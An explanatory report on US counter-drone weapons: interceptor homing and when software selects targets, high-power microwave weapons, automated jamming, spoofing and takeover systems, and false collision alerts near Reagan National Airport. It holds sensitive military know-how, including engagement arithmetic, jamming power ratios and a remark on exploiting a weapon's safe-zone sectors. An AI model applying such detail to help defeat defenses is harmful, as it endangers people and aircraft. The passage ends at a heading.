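While the interceptor flies toward its target, the ground radar keeps tracking the target and the crew's software sends the interceptor corrections by radio. A pilot can also fly the interceptor by hand. Business Insider's *Western soldiers are turning to Xbox controllers* (2025) describes US soldiers in Poland steering Merops interceptors with game controllers, in crews of a commander, a pilot and two technicians.

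The interceptor has its own sensor, called the seeker, which may be a camera, a heat sensor, a small radar or a receiver for the drone's radio signals. Once the seeker picks up an object, the software measures the direction to it many times a second and steers toward a collision. This is called homing, or terminal guidance, and it ends when the interceptor rams the drone or sets off a warhead close by.

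An interceptor that misses may have enough power left to try again. At a demonstration in Poland, a Merops interceptor missed a replica of a Shahed, circled back, missed again and came down by parachute, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine proved this drone-killer works*. Other designs fly home or destroy themselves. An interceptor also needs a way to land or destroy itself when the operator calls off an attack, because its warhead is still live.

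### Why software steers at the end

At 110 meters per second, an interceptor closes the last 500 meters in about 4.5 seconds. If the pilot steers by video that takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and needs another 0.3 seconds to react, the two aircraft are 55 meters closer before the interceptor begins to turn. In that time, a drone that swerves at 10 meters per second moves five meters sideways, about ten times the width of a small quadcopter. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force called speed control in this final phase the hardest part for any operator to master, according to Janes' *Special Report* (2026).

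Ground radar can't guide the final approach precisely enough either, because its position errors grow with distance. An error of a quarter of a degree misplaces a drone by 13 meters at 3 km, but by less than half a meter at 100 meters. Lockheed Martin's *Principles of Weapon Control Systems II* (2015), a set of lecture slides, makes the same general argument for a sensor close to the target.

Radio links can also fail. An enemy may jam them, or the ground may block the signal when a drone flies low, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* explains for attack drones. An interceptor that homes by itself can still hit its target without a link. But the command to break off travels over that link, so the operator can no longer stop the attack once the link fails.

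A shortage of pilots is a more practical reason. The president of the US drone maker Powerus argued in an interview with Terrill (2026), in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, that most Ukrainian interceptors are flown by hand and that Ukraine has brigades of experienced drone pilots, which other countries lack. Powerus has an interest in this argument because it sells an automated alternative, but the difficulty of the last few seconds of an interception supports it.

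The time pressure depends on the direction of approach. If an interceptor flying at 78 meters per second chases a Shahed flying at 63, it gains 15 meters per second, so the last 500 meters take 33 seconds. A pilot could fly much of that distance by hand. A Coyote, a faster interceptor at about 160 meters per second, would cover the same gap in 2.2 seconds if it approached the Shahed head-on.

### Locking on before or after launch

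With lock-on before launch, the seeker picks up the target before the weapon leaves the launcher. A soldier with a Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, aims at an aircraft and waits for a tone that confirms the heat seeker has found it. Before firing, the soldier can check that the seeker and the sight point at the same aircraft. This method limits the weapon's range because the seeker must detect the target from the ground, and a small electric drone gives off little heat.

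With lock-on after launch, the crew sends the interceptor toward where the drone should be, and the seeker finds it. This works at much longer range, but nobody can check the lock before firing.

An operator may still be able to check a homing weapon in flight. In Ukraine, NORDA Dynamics sells a module for attack drones with a feature it calls "pixel lock". A pilot flies the drone normally and marks a target on the video screen, and the software then flies the drone the remaining distance. DroneXL (2026) reports that early modules could do this from 400 meters and the summer 2025 version from 2,000. At 30 meters per second, that lengthens the automated part of the flight from 13 seconds to 67. The pilot still selects the target, but from a smaller image, and more can change before the drone arrives.

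### How another aircraft can end up in front of the seeker

A seeker that locks on after launch has to search for the drone, and the size of the search area depends on how well the crew knows where the drone is:

*search radius = radar error + drone's speed × time since the last update*

The second term accounts for the drone turning in any direction after the last update. If the radar error is 50 meters and the update is two seconds old, a drone flying at 30 meters per second is within 110 meters of its last reported position. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before the seeker switches on, the drone could be anywhere within 350 meters, an area about ten times as large.

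If 20 friendly drones are flying at random over the surrounding four square kilometers, the chance that at least one is inside the smaller circle is 17%, compared with 87% for the larger circle. The seeker won't necessarily lock onto a friendly drone inside the circle, but the software has to distinguish that drone from the hostile one.

A camera may not provide enough detail for that. With a 20-degree field of view, a camera covers a width of 176 meters from 500 meters away. To cover the whole 700-meter circle at once, it would have to start searching from about 2 km away. At that distance, a half-meter quadcopter would fill less than one pixel of an image 1,280 pixels wide. A zoom lens would make the quadcopter larger in the image but shrink the area the camera covers.

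The operator has the same problem when deciding whether to call off the attack. At 500 meters, the quadcopter is about four pixels wide on the screen. At 100 meters it is 18 pixels wide, which might be enough to recognize it, but the interceptor is then less than a second from impact.

Designers and commanders can reduce the risk by limiting the search:

- **Time:** The software gives up if the seeker finds nothing within, say, five seconds. Without a limit, an interceptor could fly on for kilometers with its seeker running.
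- **Area:** The software may attack only inside a box around the expected meeting point, so an aircraft outside it is safe even if the seeker detects it.
- **Altitude:** If the 20 friendly drones are spread evenly between the ground and 400 meters, restricting the search to a band 100 meters deep lowers the 87% chance to 39%.

Under all three limits, a hostile drone may escape by turning or climbing sharply out of the permitted space. The limits reduce the number of aircraft that the seeker might find, but they do not help identify them. A helicopter flying at 60 meters per second covers almost 2.3 km during the interceptor's 38-second flight, so it could enter the box after the crew has checked that the airspace is clear. The base can lower this risk by keeping its own aircraft away until the interceptor has finished.

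### When homing becomes target selection

Homing carries out a human choice as long as the software pursues an object that an operator has picked, either individually or as part of a specific group, but it becomes target selection once the software may attack any other object.

Suppose an operator approves an attack on track 14, and the seeker finds two drones near the expected position. If the software compares both with the radar track to identify track 14, it is still carrying out the operator's choice. If it picks the wrong one and hits a friendly drone, that is an unintended engagement, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the software is allowed to attack whichever drone is easier to hit, it is selecting the target.

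The same interceptor can stop being semi-autonomous after a miss. If track 14 has crashed by the time the interceptor comes around again, and the software turns it toward track 15, which nobody picked, the software has selected a target. To stay semi-autonomous, the interceptor would have to break off or prompt the operator to choose.

Approving a launch is also different from selecting a target. An operator who sends an interceptor north to attack any Shahed it finds has approved the launch but has not selected a target. A pilot who launches with no target in mind can still select one later by marking it on the screen.

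Powerus's product line shows both arrangements. Pilots fly the Guardian 1 by hand. The Guardian 2's launch toward a threat detected by radar is largely automated, but a person has to steer the final attack and so selects the target. The company calls the new Guardian 3 "fully autonomous" because it can launch on a radar cue, find the drone and strike it. Despite that label, the Guardian 3 is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the track first, but if it can attack on the radar cue alone, the software selects the target. The company's description, as Terrill reports it, fits either case.

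Directive 3000.09 treats munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in the search area. It doesn't specify how high that chance must be, so a crew in crowded airspace could arguably comply even with a friendly drone nearby.

### Who selects the target in US systems

In May 2026, the counter-drone task force awarded Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the company, which makes Merops and the smaller Bumblebee, a quadcopter that rams other drones. Raytheon makes Coyote, a tube-launched interceptor whose Block 2 version has a jet engine and a fragmentation warhead. Anduril makes Anvil, a quadcopter that also rams drones, and Roadrunner, a jet-powered aircraft that takes off vertically. Roadrunner's "M" version carries a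 warhead. BAE Systems makes APKWS, a kit that adds laser guidance to unguided rockets.

| System | What it homes on | Who normally selects the target | Can the operator call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merops | Radio, radar or heat signals | Operator | Yes, while a pilot has a link |
| Bumblebee V2 | Camera image | Operator | Probably, while the link works |
| Coyote Block 2 | Radio-frequency seeker | Operator, through command software | Unclear |
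| Anvil | Camera image | Operator, according to Anduril | Probably, while the link works |
| Roadrunner-M | Its own seeker | Operator, according to Anduril | Yes, according to Anduril |
| APKWS | Reflected laser light | Whoever aims the laser | Yes, by moving the laser |

The entries for Merops rest mainly on official descriptions. The War Department says the Perennial Autonomy systems combine "autonomous targeting" with human authority over the use of lethal force. That could mean that a person picks each drone to attack, or it could mean much less human control, because shooting down a drone with nobody aboard is not lethal in the usual sense. Forces News reports that Merops can seek out targets autonomously, and United24 Media's *NATO deploys AI-powered Merops system to counter Russian drone threats* describes control software that allows manual or automated decisions. These brief news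 reports describe what the system can do, but they don't show that US crews let the software choose targets.

Accounts of Bumblebee differ in a similar way. In *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), a source close to the company says that software identifies possible targets and the operator chooses among them, and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. However, in the U.S. Army's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS*, Rowley says the newer V2's target recognition lets it "lock on and engage an adversary drone autonomously". Both statements can be true if the operator picks the drone and the software then carries out the engagement. That reading also fits the July test, in which the operator had to get a lock on the target.

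Coyote's targets are mostly chosen on the ground. Mönch's *Raytheon Cleared for COYOTE Block 2 Sales via FMS* reports that the Block 2 relies on a ground radar for fire control and on FAAD C2 for command. An operator normally starts the fire order in FAAD C2. Army Recognition's *Pentagon awards Raytheon $5.04B Army contract for Coyote counter-UAS and KuRFS radars* reports that the interceptor can stay in the air for a few minutes and attack again if it misses. What the software is allowed to do between the two attempts is therefore important, but the published descriptions don't specify it.

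Some interceptors can come back, which lets a crew launch before deciding whether to attack. Anduril advertises that Roadrunner can fly home and land if the crew doesn't need it. The Navy announced in March 2025 that it would put Roadrunner-M and Coyote on some destroyers, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Raytheon makes a similar claim for the Coyote Block 3NK, which disables drones without using a warhead and can loiter, return and fly again, according to ADS's *Raytheon's Coyote NK variant defeats multiple drone swarms*. A crew with such an interceptor could launch it at an unknown track and use the 38-second flight to identify the track. But if the crew lets a loitering interceptor attack whatever arrives next, the software selects the targets.

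APKWS leaves the least to the seeker. A person or a vehicle's sight points a laser at the drone, and the rocket follows light that carries the right pulse code. The rocket won't home in on a nearby friendly aircraft unless that aircraft crosses the beam. The operator can divert the rocket by moving the laser, but it will still come down somewhere. If software chose the track and aimed the same rocket's laser, the software would be selecting the target. APKWS could become very common, since the Pentagon and BAE have agreed on a framework for producing up to 25,000 kits a year (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, BAE sign deal for up to 25,000 precision-guided munition kits*).

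### Test and combat results

Merops has the longest combat record of the interceptor drones, mostly from use by Ukraine. US military officials told Business Insider in November 2025 that Ukraine had used it to destroy more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones. United24 Media cites later reports of nearly 1,900 intercepts and a success rate of about 95%. It is unclear whether that rate is per launch or per target. If a crew fires three interceptors at one Shahed and only one hits, the success rate is 33% per launch but 100% per target.

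The cost figures are also slightly inconsistent. *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* (Rozouvan, 2025) cites a US Army spokesman who said that about $15 million worth of interceptors had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds, and that one interceptor costs about a tenth as much as a Shahed. These figures imply about 1.3 kills per interceptor, but an interceptor doesn't survive a hit, so at least one of the figures must be a loose estimate.

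Far fewer American results have been reported. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress in April 2026 that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the start of the war with Iran. He praised them but did not say how many Shaheds they had shot down, according to Altman (2026), *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*. In July, US forces used Merops to destroy a Shahed in Kuwait, according to NV's *Ukraine-tested U.S. drone downs Iranian Shahed over Kuwait*. *США вперше збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, випробуваним в Україні* (2026), from another Ukrainian outlet, 24 Канал, calls this the first such kill by US forces. If so, Driscoll's praise in April rested on Ukraine's results. By October the Army had nevertheless made Merops a program of record, meaning a formally established purchase program, after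 a process that took 142 days, according to Newdick (2026), *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*.

At the Falcon Peak 2025 exercise, Army officials said Coyote had scored 170 combat kills and was deployed at 36 sites outside the United States, according to TWZ's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. Without the number of launches, this figure gives no success rate. Raytheon told Axios that a Coyote Block 3NK had brought down several drones at once at an Army exercise, and supplied the footage (*RTX downs drone swarms at Army trials*, 2026). Trevithick's *New Coyote Anti-Drone Interceptor Swaps Jet Engine For Rocket Power* (2026) reports that faster targets have since led to a new rocket-powered Coyote. Its higher speed would leave an operator even less time to call off a head-on attack.

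The July 2026 test of Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning, Georgia, provides the best public view of homing because reporters could watch the interceptor's video. Janes reported that it locked onto a drone at low altitude and then lost the track. An operator explained that the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees and does better against blue sky. A few times, the interceptor narrowly missed the drone before hitting it. Rowley saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

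The conditions were also fairly easy. Janes reports that the target drones flew preprogrammed paths and that the pilots were experienced soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment. The task force is nevertheless considering Bumblebee V2 for bases in the United States, where it could fly near civilian aircraft. Scher (2026), in *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, presents it as low-risk because it rams its target and carries no explosives. That reduces the damage on the ground, but it doesn't help the seeker find the right drone. Rowley wants novices to fly the next assessment, which would better show how much the software can do.

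## Microwave weapons that affect every drone in the beam

Unlike an interceptor, which goes after one drone, a high-power microwave weapon sends a burst of radio energy through a wide cone of air and can bring down a whole swarm at once, along with any friendly drone inside the cone. The operator therefore approves firing into a volume of air at a particular moment, and has to know which drones are hostile and what else is flying there.

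### How microwaves stop a drone

A small drone usually has a plastic body, so its wires have little shielding and pick up microwaves like antennas. This creates voltages too high for the circuits attached to the wires. The effect is strongest when a wire is about half a wavelength long. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) models a weapon that transmits at 2.45 GHz, the frequency microwave ovens use. Half a wavelength at that frequency is 6 cm, a common length for the wires that carry commands to a drone's motor controllers. In the model, a field of 300 volts per meter puts about 45 volts on such a wire, and 20 to 40 volts is enough to ruin the transistors in the controller.

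Weaker pulses can upset electronics without damaging them, because a chip may read the stray voltage as data. *Analysis of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Effects on PWM Command Interpretation* describes an earlier experiment in which interference corrupted the readings sent from a drone's motion sensor to its flight computer and paralyzed the drone. A restart might fix this fault, but a quadcopter that loses its motors 50 meters up hits the ground in a little over three seconds.

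Unlike a jammer, a microwave weapon also works on drones that don't use a radio link. In December 2025, the US company Epirus used its Leonidas weapon to disable a drone steered through a fiber-optic cable, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Demonstrates Microwave Weapon Defeating Fiber-Optic FPV Drones*.

The operator has little control over what a drone does after the beam hits it, and can't make it land gently. *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study* reports that high-power interference affects most electronics even if the attacker knows nothing about the target, but that it can't alter the target's data in a chosen way.

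### Range and beam width

The power that reaches a drone depends on the transmitter, the antenna and the distance:

*S = PG ÷ (4πR²)*

- S is the power density at the drone, in watts per square meter.
- P is the transmitter's power, in watts.
- G is the antenna's gain, meaning how many times stronger the signal is in the beam than it would be if the antenna spread the same power evenly in all directions.
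- R is the distance to the drone, in meters.

The term 4πR² is the surface area of a sphere with radius R. Doubling the distance makes that area four times as large, so the power density falls to a quarter. The electric field, which sets the voltage on the wires, falls by half. In Jafari and Anbarjafari's example, a 25-kilowatt transmitter with a gain of about 130 produces 650 watts per square meter at 20 meters and 160 at 40 meters. They simulated 10,000 shots with random errors in aim, power and wire position. The beam disabled the drone 51% of the time at 20 meters and 13% of the time at 40 meters, so a drone can survive inside the beam.

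Military weapons can be far more powerful. Some produce more than 100 megawatts, according to *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a short briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. With the antenna from the example, 100 megawatts would produce 300 volts per meter at about 2 km, although a very short pulse may need a stronger field to do the same damage.

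Shielding can also make a drone much harder to stop. *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) estimates that a weapon firing about 1,000 pulses per second has a better than 99% chance of stopping a vulnerable drone within a tenth of a second. If the drone can withstand ten times as much energy, the chance is only about 20% after a full second. At that rate, the beam would need about 21 seconds to reach 99%, and a drone approaching at 30 meters per second would come 630 meters closer in that time.

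The width of the beam follows from its angle:

*width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)*

A ten-degree beam is 175 meters wide at 1 km, with a cross-section of about 24,000 square meters, more than three soccer fields. Engineers usually measure the beam's angle between the points where the power density has dropped to half, so a drone just outside the nominal beam still receives almost half as much as one in the middle. The beam continues past its target, and at 2 km it is 350 meters wide and has a quarter of the power density it has at 1 km.

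Designers can't easily make a microwave beam as narrow as a laser's. The beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter. At a wavelength of 20 cm, a ten-degree beam needs an antenna 1.4 meters across, and a one-degree beam needs one 14 meters across.

### What the operator approves

Seen from a microwave weapon 1 km away, two drones flying 20 meters apart are only about one degree apart. A ten-degree beam aimed at a hostile drone would also cover one of the base's own drones flying that close to it. GAO warns that such weapons affect everything in an area, "whether friend or foe".

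Suppose an operator correctly identifies twelve hostile drones and selects them as a group, but the microwave pulse also hits a thirteenth that nobody selected, perhaps one the radar never detected. An undetected drone is at risk anywhere in a microwave weapon's beam, whereas a gun or an interceptor usually endangers it only if it crosses the line of fire.

The risk to friendly drones can be substantial over a busy base. If 20 of them are spread at random over four square kilometers, at heights that the beam covers, a ten-degree beam has a 36% chance of containing at least one within 1 km of the weapon. Pointing the beam upward would reduce that chance if the friendly drones were flying low.

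The operator can't stop a pulse after firing it either, because it travels 1 km in about three millionths of a second. If the weapon needs several pulses, the operator can cancel the later ones, but the first may already have brought down the wrong drone.

### THOR and Leonidas

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Tactical High-power Operational Responder, or THOR, to defend bases against drone swarms. Popular Science's *The Air Force used microwave energy to take down a drone swarm* reports a successful demonstration in February 2021 at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Rogers's *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration* reports that the laboratory flew a swarm at THOR there on April 5, 2023, using types of drone it had not tried before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *THOR Hammers Drone Swarm with High-Power Microwaves* reports that this was the laboratory's first test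 on that scale and that THOR disabled the swarm with a wide beam. The laboratory tested its own weapon and described the number of drones only as "numerous", so the result is hard to compare with others.

Leonidas's pulses can last about 100,000 times as long as those of traditional microwave weapons, and are meant to confuse a drone's electronics until they shut down. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, said that traditional weapons send an extremely powerful pulse lasting about ten nanoseconds, while Leonidas's lasts up to a millisecond, according to TWZ's *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave*.

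The Army's version has about 150 amplifier modules in a flat array, which steers the beam electronically. Lowery's rule of thumb is that range grows in proportion to the number of modules. This fits the formula, because doubling the modules doubles both the power and the gain. That quadruples the power density at a given distance, so the weapon can reach twice as far.

Lowery also said that Leonidas creates a dome of interference that drones fly into and does not aim at particular drones or swarms. If a crew left such a field on for ten minutes, neither a person nor the software would select the drones that entered it. But in Epirus's 2025 demonstration, the weapon had to turn its beam from one group of drones to another on the opposite side, so "dome" seems to overstate the area it covers at one time.

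The Army ordered four prototypes in January 2023 for $66.1 million, according to JED's *Epirus Secures IFPC-HPM Upgrade Contract from US Army* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Army receives first Epirus-built drone zapper prototype* (2023) reports that Epirus delivered the first after an Army-sponsored acceptance test in Nevada. An Army unit received the weapons in February 2024. In May, the Army's chief of staff told senators that the Army was preparing to send some to the Middle East, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM bound* (2024). They went to the Philippines the following spring. TWZ reports that the Army was pleased with both deployments, but its source is Lowery, and it doesn't report any combat kills.

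In July 2025, Epirus announced a $43.6 million contract for two second-generation systems. Lowery expects them to have 2.5 times the first generation's range in the same size package. By the formula, that requires about six times the power density, but the new system produces only 30% more power. Most of the gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as pulses that upset electronics more efficiently.

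The Army has also developed its own microwave weapon, Honey Badger, which it was testing in June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (2026). Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* reports that the Marine Corps has ordered a vehicle-mounted system from Epirus.

### The 49-drone demonstration and the Army's tests

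On August 26, 2025, Epirus demonstrated a first-generation Leonidas to invited military and foreign observers at Camp Atterbury, Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), the weapon disabled all 61 drones the company flew in five scenarios, including a final swarm of 49 that fell after one pulse. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), written by the only reporter present, confirms that the weapon crippled all 49 at once and identifies them as quadcopters.

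The demonstration is good evidence that one pulse can stop many small drones. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the weapon stopped the 61 drones in only about seven separate engagements. Epirus ran the event, limited the distances to suit the site and arranged the flights for spectators. Its account gives no ranges and describes no tests against hardened drones, large ones like the Shahed, or swarms with friendly drones mixed in.

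Soldiers ran a more realistic test during the Philippine exercise in April 2025. Their battery commander said they had shown that they could defeat swarms in a tropical environment (Sandall, 2025, *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025*). The crew also used another counter-drone system, so the article attributes the result to "layered effects". It doesn't report how many drones each weapon stopped. In June 2026, operators at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones, and all 12 fell, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*.

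### Protecting friendly aircraft and electronics

The simplest way to protect friendly drones is to keep them out of the area. But the base might need those drones to look for the attackers, and it can't send interceptor drones into the same area while the microwave weapon is firing.

Crews can also steer the beam around a friendly drone. At Camp Atterbury, two drones flew close together, a spectator picked the one on the right, and Leonidas brought it down without affecting the other. Epirus credits software control of the waveform but doesn't say how far apart the drones were or how far they were from the weapon. The operators may have pointed the beam to one side, so that the second drone received too little energy to fail. If a ten-degree beam is centered on the target, a drone 20 meters to the side is outside the nominal beam only when the target is within about 230 meters of the weapon.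 The demonstration shows that a crew can sometimes spare a neighboring drone, probably at short range, but not that it could do so in a dense swarm.

Another option is to prevent the weapon from firing into whole sectors. Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) advertises "software-controlled safe zones" for friendly people and equipment. A base might block a 20-degree sector toward its runway, but that sector is 350 meters wide at 1 km. An attacker who learned of it could fly drones in through it.

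If there is time, it is safer for the crew to wait for a friendly drone to clear the beam's path before firing. A friendly quadcopter flying at 15 meters per second needs about 12 seconds to cross a beam 175 meters wide. In that time, a hostile drone flying twice as fast comes 350 meters closer. That is more than a third of the last kilometer before the base, the layer the Army's weapon was designed for.

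The military could also harden its own drones with shielding and filters. Attackers can do the same, but Lowery told TWZ that the right frequencies can get through to hardened electronics. If he is right, hardening would also give friendly drones less protection.

Microwave weapons could also affect crewed aircraft. The safety assessment of the Pentagon's laser found no undue risk to passenger aircraft, according to the FAA (2026), but it doesn't settle the risk from a microwave weapon, whose beam is far wider. Lowery has indicated that Leonidas transmits in the L-band (1 to 2 GHz), which GPS and aircraft transponders also use. A receiver can lose a faint signal at power levels much too low to destroy a drone, so the safe distance for an aircraft may be greater than the weapon's effective range. *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports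 that five federal departments agreed in November 2026 on a process for evaluating counter-drone technologies before deployment. That process might be a way to determine the risk to aircraft.

Epirus says the Nevada test confirmed that the weapon was safe for personnel and fuel. Its brochure calls Leonidas "human safe" and says it emits no ionizing radiation. But non-ionizing microwaves can still heat tissue and interfere with pacemakers. GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a longer report with the same main title as the briefing, notes that microwaves also pass through walls that don't conduct electricity. Medical equipment and radios inside a wooden building could therefore be exposed even if they can't be seen from outside.

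### Who fires the prototypes

Public accounts suggest that operators decide when to fire the Army's prototypes, but do not rule out an automatic mode. According to Sandall, operators in the Philippines could use a camera to positively identify the drones before engaging them. Scoles describes operators firing at White Sands. Neither says whether a person had to approve each pulse. Pentagon policy might permit automatic fire if the weapon counts as non-lethal, but that would not show that crews fire it automatically.

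The Army has paid for more automation. In 2024, a contract change worth almost $17 million added closed-loop fire control, partly to reduce delays in engaging targets, JED reports. A closed loop keeps correcting the aim, as on the Phalanx, but doesn't necessarily change who selects the targets.

According to GAO, before the Pentagon fields any directed-energy prototype, it reviews whether the prototype is likely to work as intended, and a combatant commander must develop a plan for using it. That plan could specify who approves a pulse, but the review doesn't require a person to approve each one.

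Leonidas is the only microwave weapon among the four systems that the Pentagon picked in October 2026 for a pilot program at US bases. Service members will operate the weapons for a year, according to *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026). The Pentagon hasn't announced which base will get Leonidas, and its list of sites has shifted between five bases and four.

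In a newer version, Epirus and two partner companies have mounted Leonidas on an uncrewed truck that can be "operated without human intervention or tele-operated", according to JED's *General Dynamics Demonstrates Leonidas C-UAS Capability on AGV* (2026). The phrase may refer only to driving. If it includes firing, the software could decide when to send a pulse through airspace that no person had checked.

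## Automated jamming, spoofing and cyber takeover

Jammers, spoofers and takeover tools interfere with the signals a drone depends on and usually leave the drone intact. An operator can stop transmitting at any time, so commanders have less reason to insist on approving each use. Some systems on the US market can respond to a drone automatically. But their transmissions also reach other receivers, and in March 2025 counter-drone equipment set off false collision alarms on airliners near Washington.

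### How each method stops a drone

A control-link jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. If the jammer and the pilot's controller have similar antennas, the strength of the noise at the drone, compared with the commands, is:

*noise ÷ commands = (jammer power ÷ controller power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²*

Suppose a 100-watt jammer defends a base against a drone with a one-watt controller. When the drone is 3 km from the jammer and 300 meters from its pilot, the jammer's noise and the pilot's commands reach it at equal strength. After the drone has flown 2 km toward the base, the noise is about 500 times as strong as the commands. Many drones hop between frequencies to resist jamming. If the jammer has to cover 80 channels at once, each gets an eightieth of the power, and the noise is only about seven times as strong as the commands.

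A drone that loses its control link follows a fail-safe setting. It may hover, land or fly back to where it took off. An attacker can change that setting so that the drone continues toward its target.

Navigation jamming drowns out the satellite signals the drone uses to calculate its position. Those signals are so faint that jamming them takes little power. The signal from a one-watt jammer is more than a million times as strong as a GPS signal at 1 km and, with nothing in between, about 160 times as strong at 100 km. A quadcopter without satellite navigation can usually stay level but may drift. In a wind of 8 meters per second, it could drift almost 500 meters in a minute. It may also be unable to find its way back, so a crew that jams both the control link and the satellite signal can prevent the fail-safe return.

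Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with false ones. If a hovering drone calculates that it is 100 meters north of its intended position, it flies 100 meters south. A crew can use this to lead a drone away from a base, but other receivers in range may also calculate false positions. Defense Advancement, a trade website, warns that spoofing can affect vehicles, aircraft and authorized drones, which makes it unsuitable in many places.

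A cyber takeover system sends commands to the drone in the drone's own radio format. The crew can then shut out the pilot and land the drone at a chosen spot, according to D-Fend Solutions' *EnforceAir Capabilities & Benefits Across the Rogue Drone Incident Lifecycle*, which describes the company's own system. Takeover gives the crew the most control over where the drone comes down, but it works only if the system can imitate the pilot's commands, which strong encryption or an unfamiliar homemade radio link can prevent.

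### Why these methods are easier to automate

The Pentagon's counter-drone handbook rates guns, nets and interceptors as having the highest risk of collateral damage, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. A jammer fires no bullets that can miss and carries no warhead. If a crew jams a friendly drone by mistake, the drone may fly home, and the crew can restore its link by switching off the jammer. Brigadier General Ross of the counter-drone task force told CTC Sentinel (2026) that US forces relied on such methods at home for a long time.

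Mistakes in jamming, spoofing or cyber takeover usually do less harm than mistakes with a gun, which makes it easier to justify letting software act first. Directive 3000.09 also exempts some non-lethal autonomous weapons from senior review.

But stopping the transmission doesn't always undo its effects. By then, a drone may have crashed, or a pilot may have turned to avoid a nonexistent aircraft and flown toward a real one.

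### Systems that can respond automatically

The best-documented example is Titan, a 33-pound jammer that detects drones by their radio signals. BlueHalo, which AeroVironment has since bought, announced in 2022 that the Pentagon had made Titan a program of record for an undisclosed customer (Defense Advancement, *Titan Counter-UAS Selected as US DoD Program of Record*, 2022). The announcement describes automated countermeasures that escalate. Such a system might first jam only the drone's control channel, then add other frequencies if the drone keeps coming.

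Titan can run hands-free, or an operator can override it, according to the reseller EOD Gear's page *Titan C-UAS by BlueHalo*. The data sheet from the manufacturer, AV, *Titan 4* (2026), also advertises "point-and-click" control. Under the directive, Titan is autonomous when it runs hands-free and semi-autonomous when an operator clicks on each drone.

D-Fend Solutions says its EnforceAir system can also detect, locate and neutralize drones in either autonomous or manual mode. The company's vice president, Feddersen (2025), told Congress that it sells takeover systems in the United States and abroad. Wylie (2024) reports in *AI-Enabled Electromagnetic Warfare Systems Launched* that Anduril's Pulsar uses onboard AI to identify and defeat drones electronically, but that description doesn't specify whether an operator has to approve the response.

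These descriptions show that automatic modes exist, but not that US commanders let crews use them. They also leave out the most important settings, such as which drones the software ignores and how far from the base it may act. Titan 4 can jam drones more than 3 km away. If a crew set it to jam every unfamiliar drone within 3 km, it would cover 28 square kilometers, which would include homes and parks where people fly drones legally at many US bases.

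Crews can limit the risk by automating only part of the response. Titan 4's satellite jamming has selectable bands and adjustable power, so a crew could perhaps let the software jam control links and leave satellite jamming off until an operator turns it on.

### False alarms near Reagan National Airport

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if one gets too close. In early March 2025, pilots near Reagan National Airport received such instructions when there was nothing to avoid. A midair collision near the airport had killed 67 people about a month earlier.

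Two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described the FAA's findings in a letter to the transportation and homeland security secretaries. TCAS had issued ten false instructions to commercial and Coast Guard aircraft, and three aircraft had broken off their landings. The FAA analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for particular frequencies, with filters to protect neighboring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms. The FAA also received no notice that it was being switched on.

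Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for testing, despite an FAA warning, on a frequency similar to the one used by TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system (Fortune, 2025). The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed Cruz's account at a Senate hearing, according to FlightGlobal. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied conducting any such test on March 1, the date Cruz gave.

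The FAA's spectrum analysis is strong evidence that counter-drone equipment caused the alerts, but it doesn't show that an automatic jammer was responsible. In their letter, the two Democrats were still asking which system it was and whether the Secret Service was testing it or responding to a drone.

TCAS uses 1,030 and 1,090 MHz, which lie between two bands that drones use for control and video, around 915 MHz and 1.2 GHz. A powerful transmitter aimed at either band can spill into the frequencies between them, which is partly why filters matter.

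### Aircraft navigation

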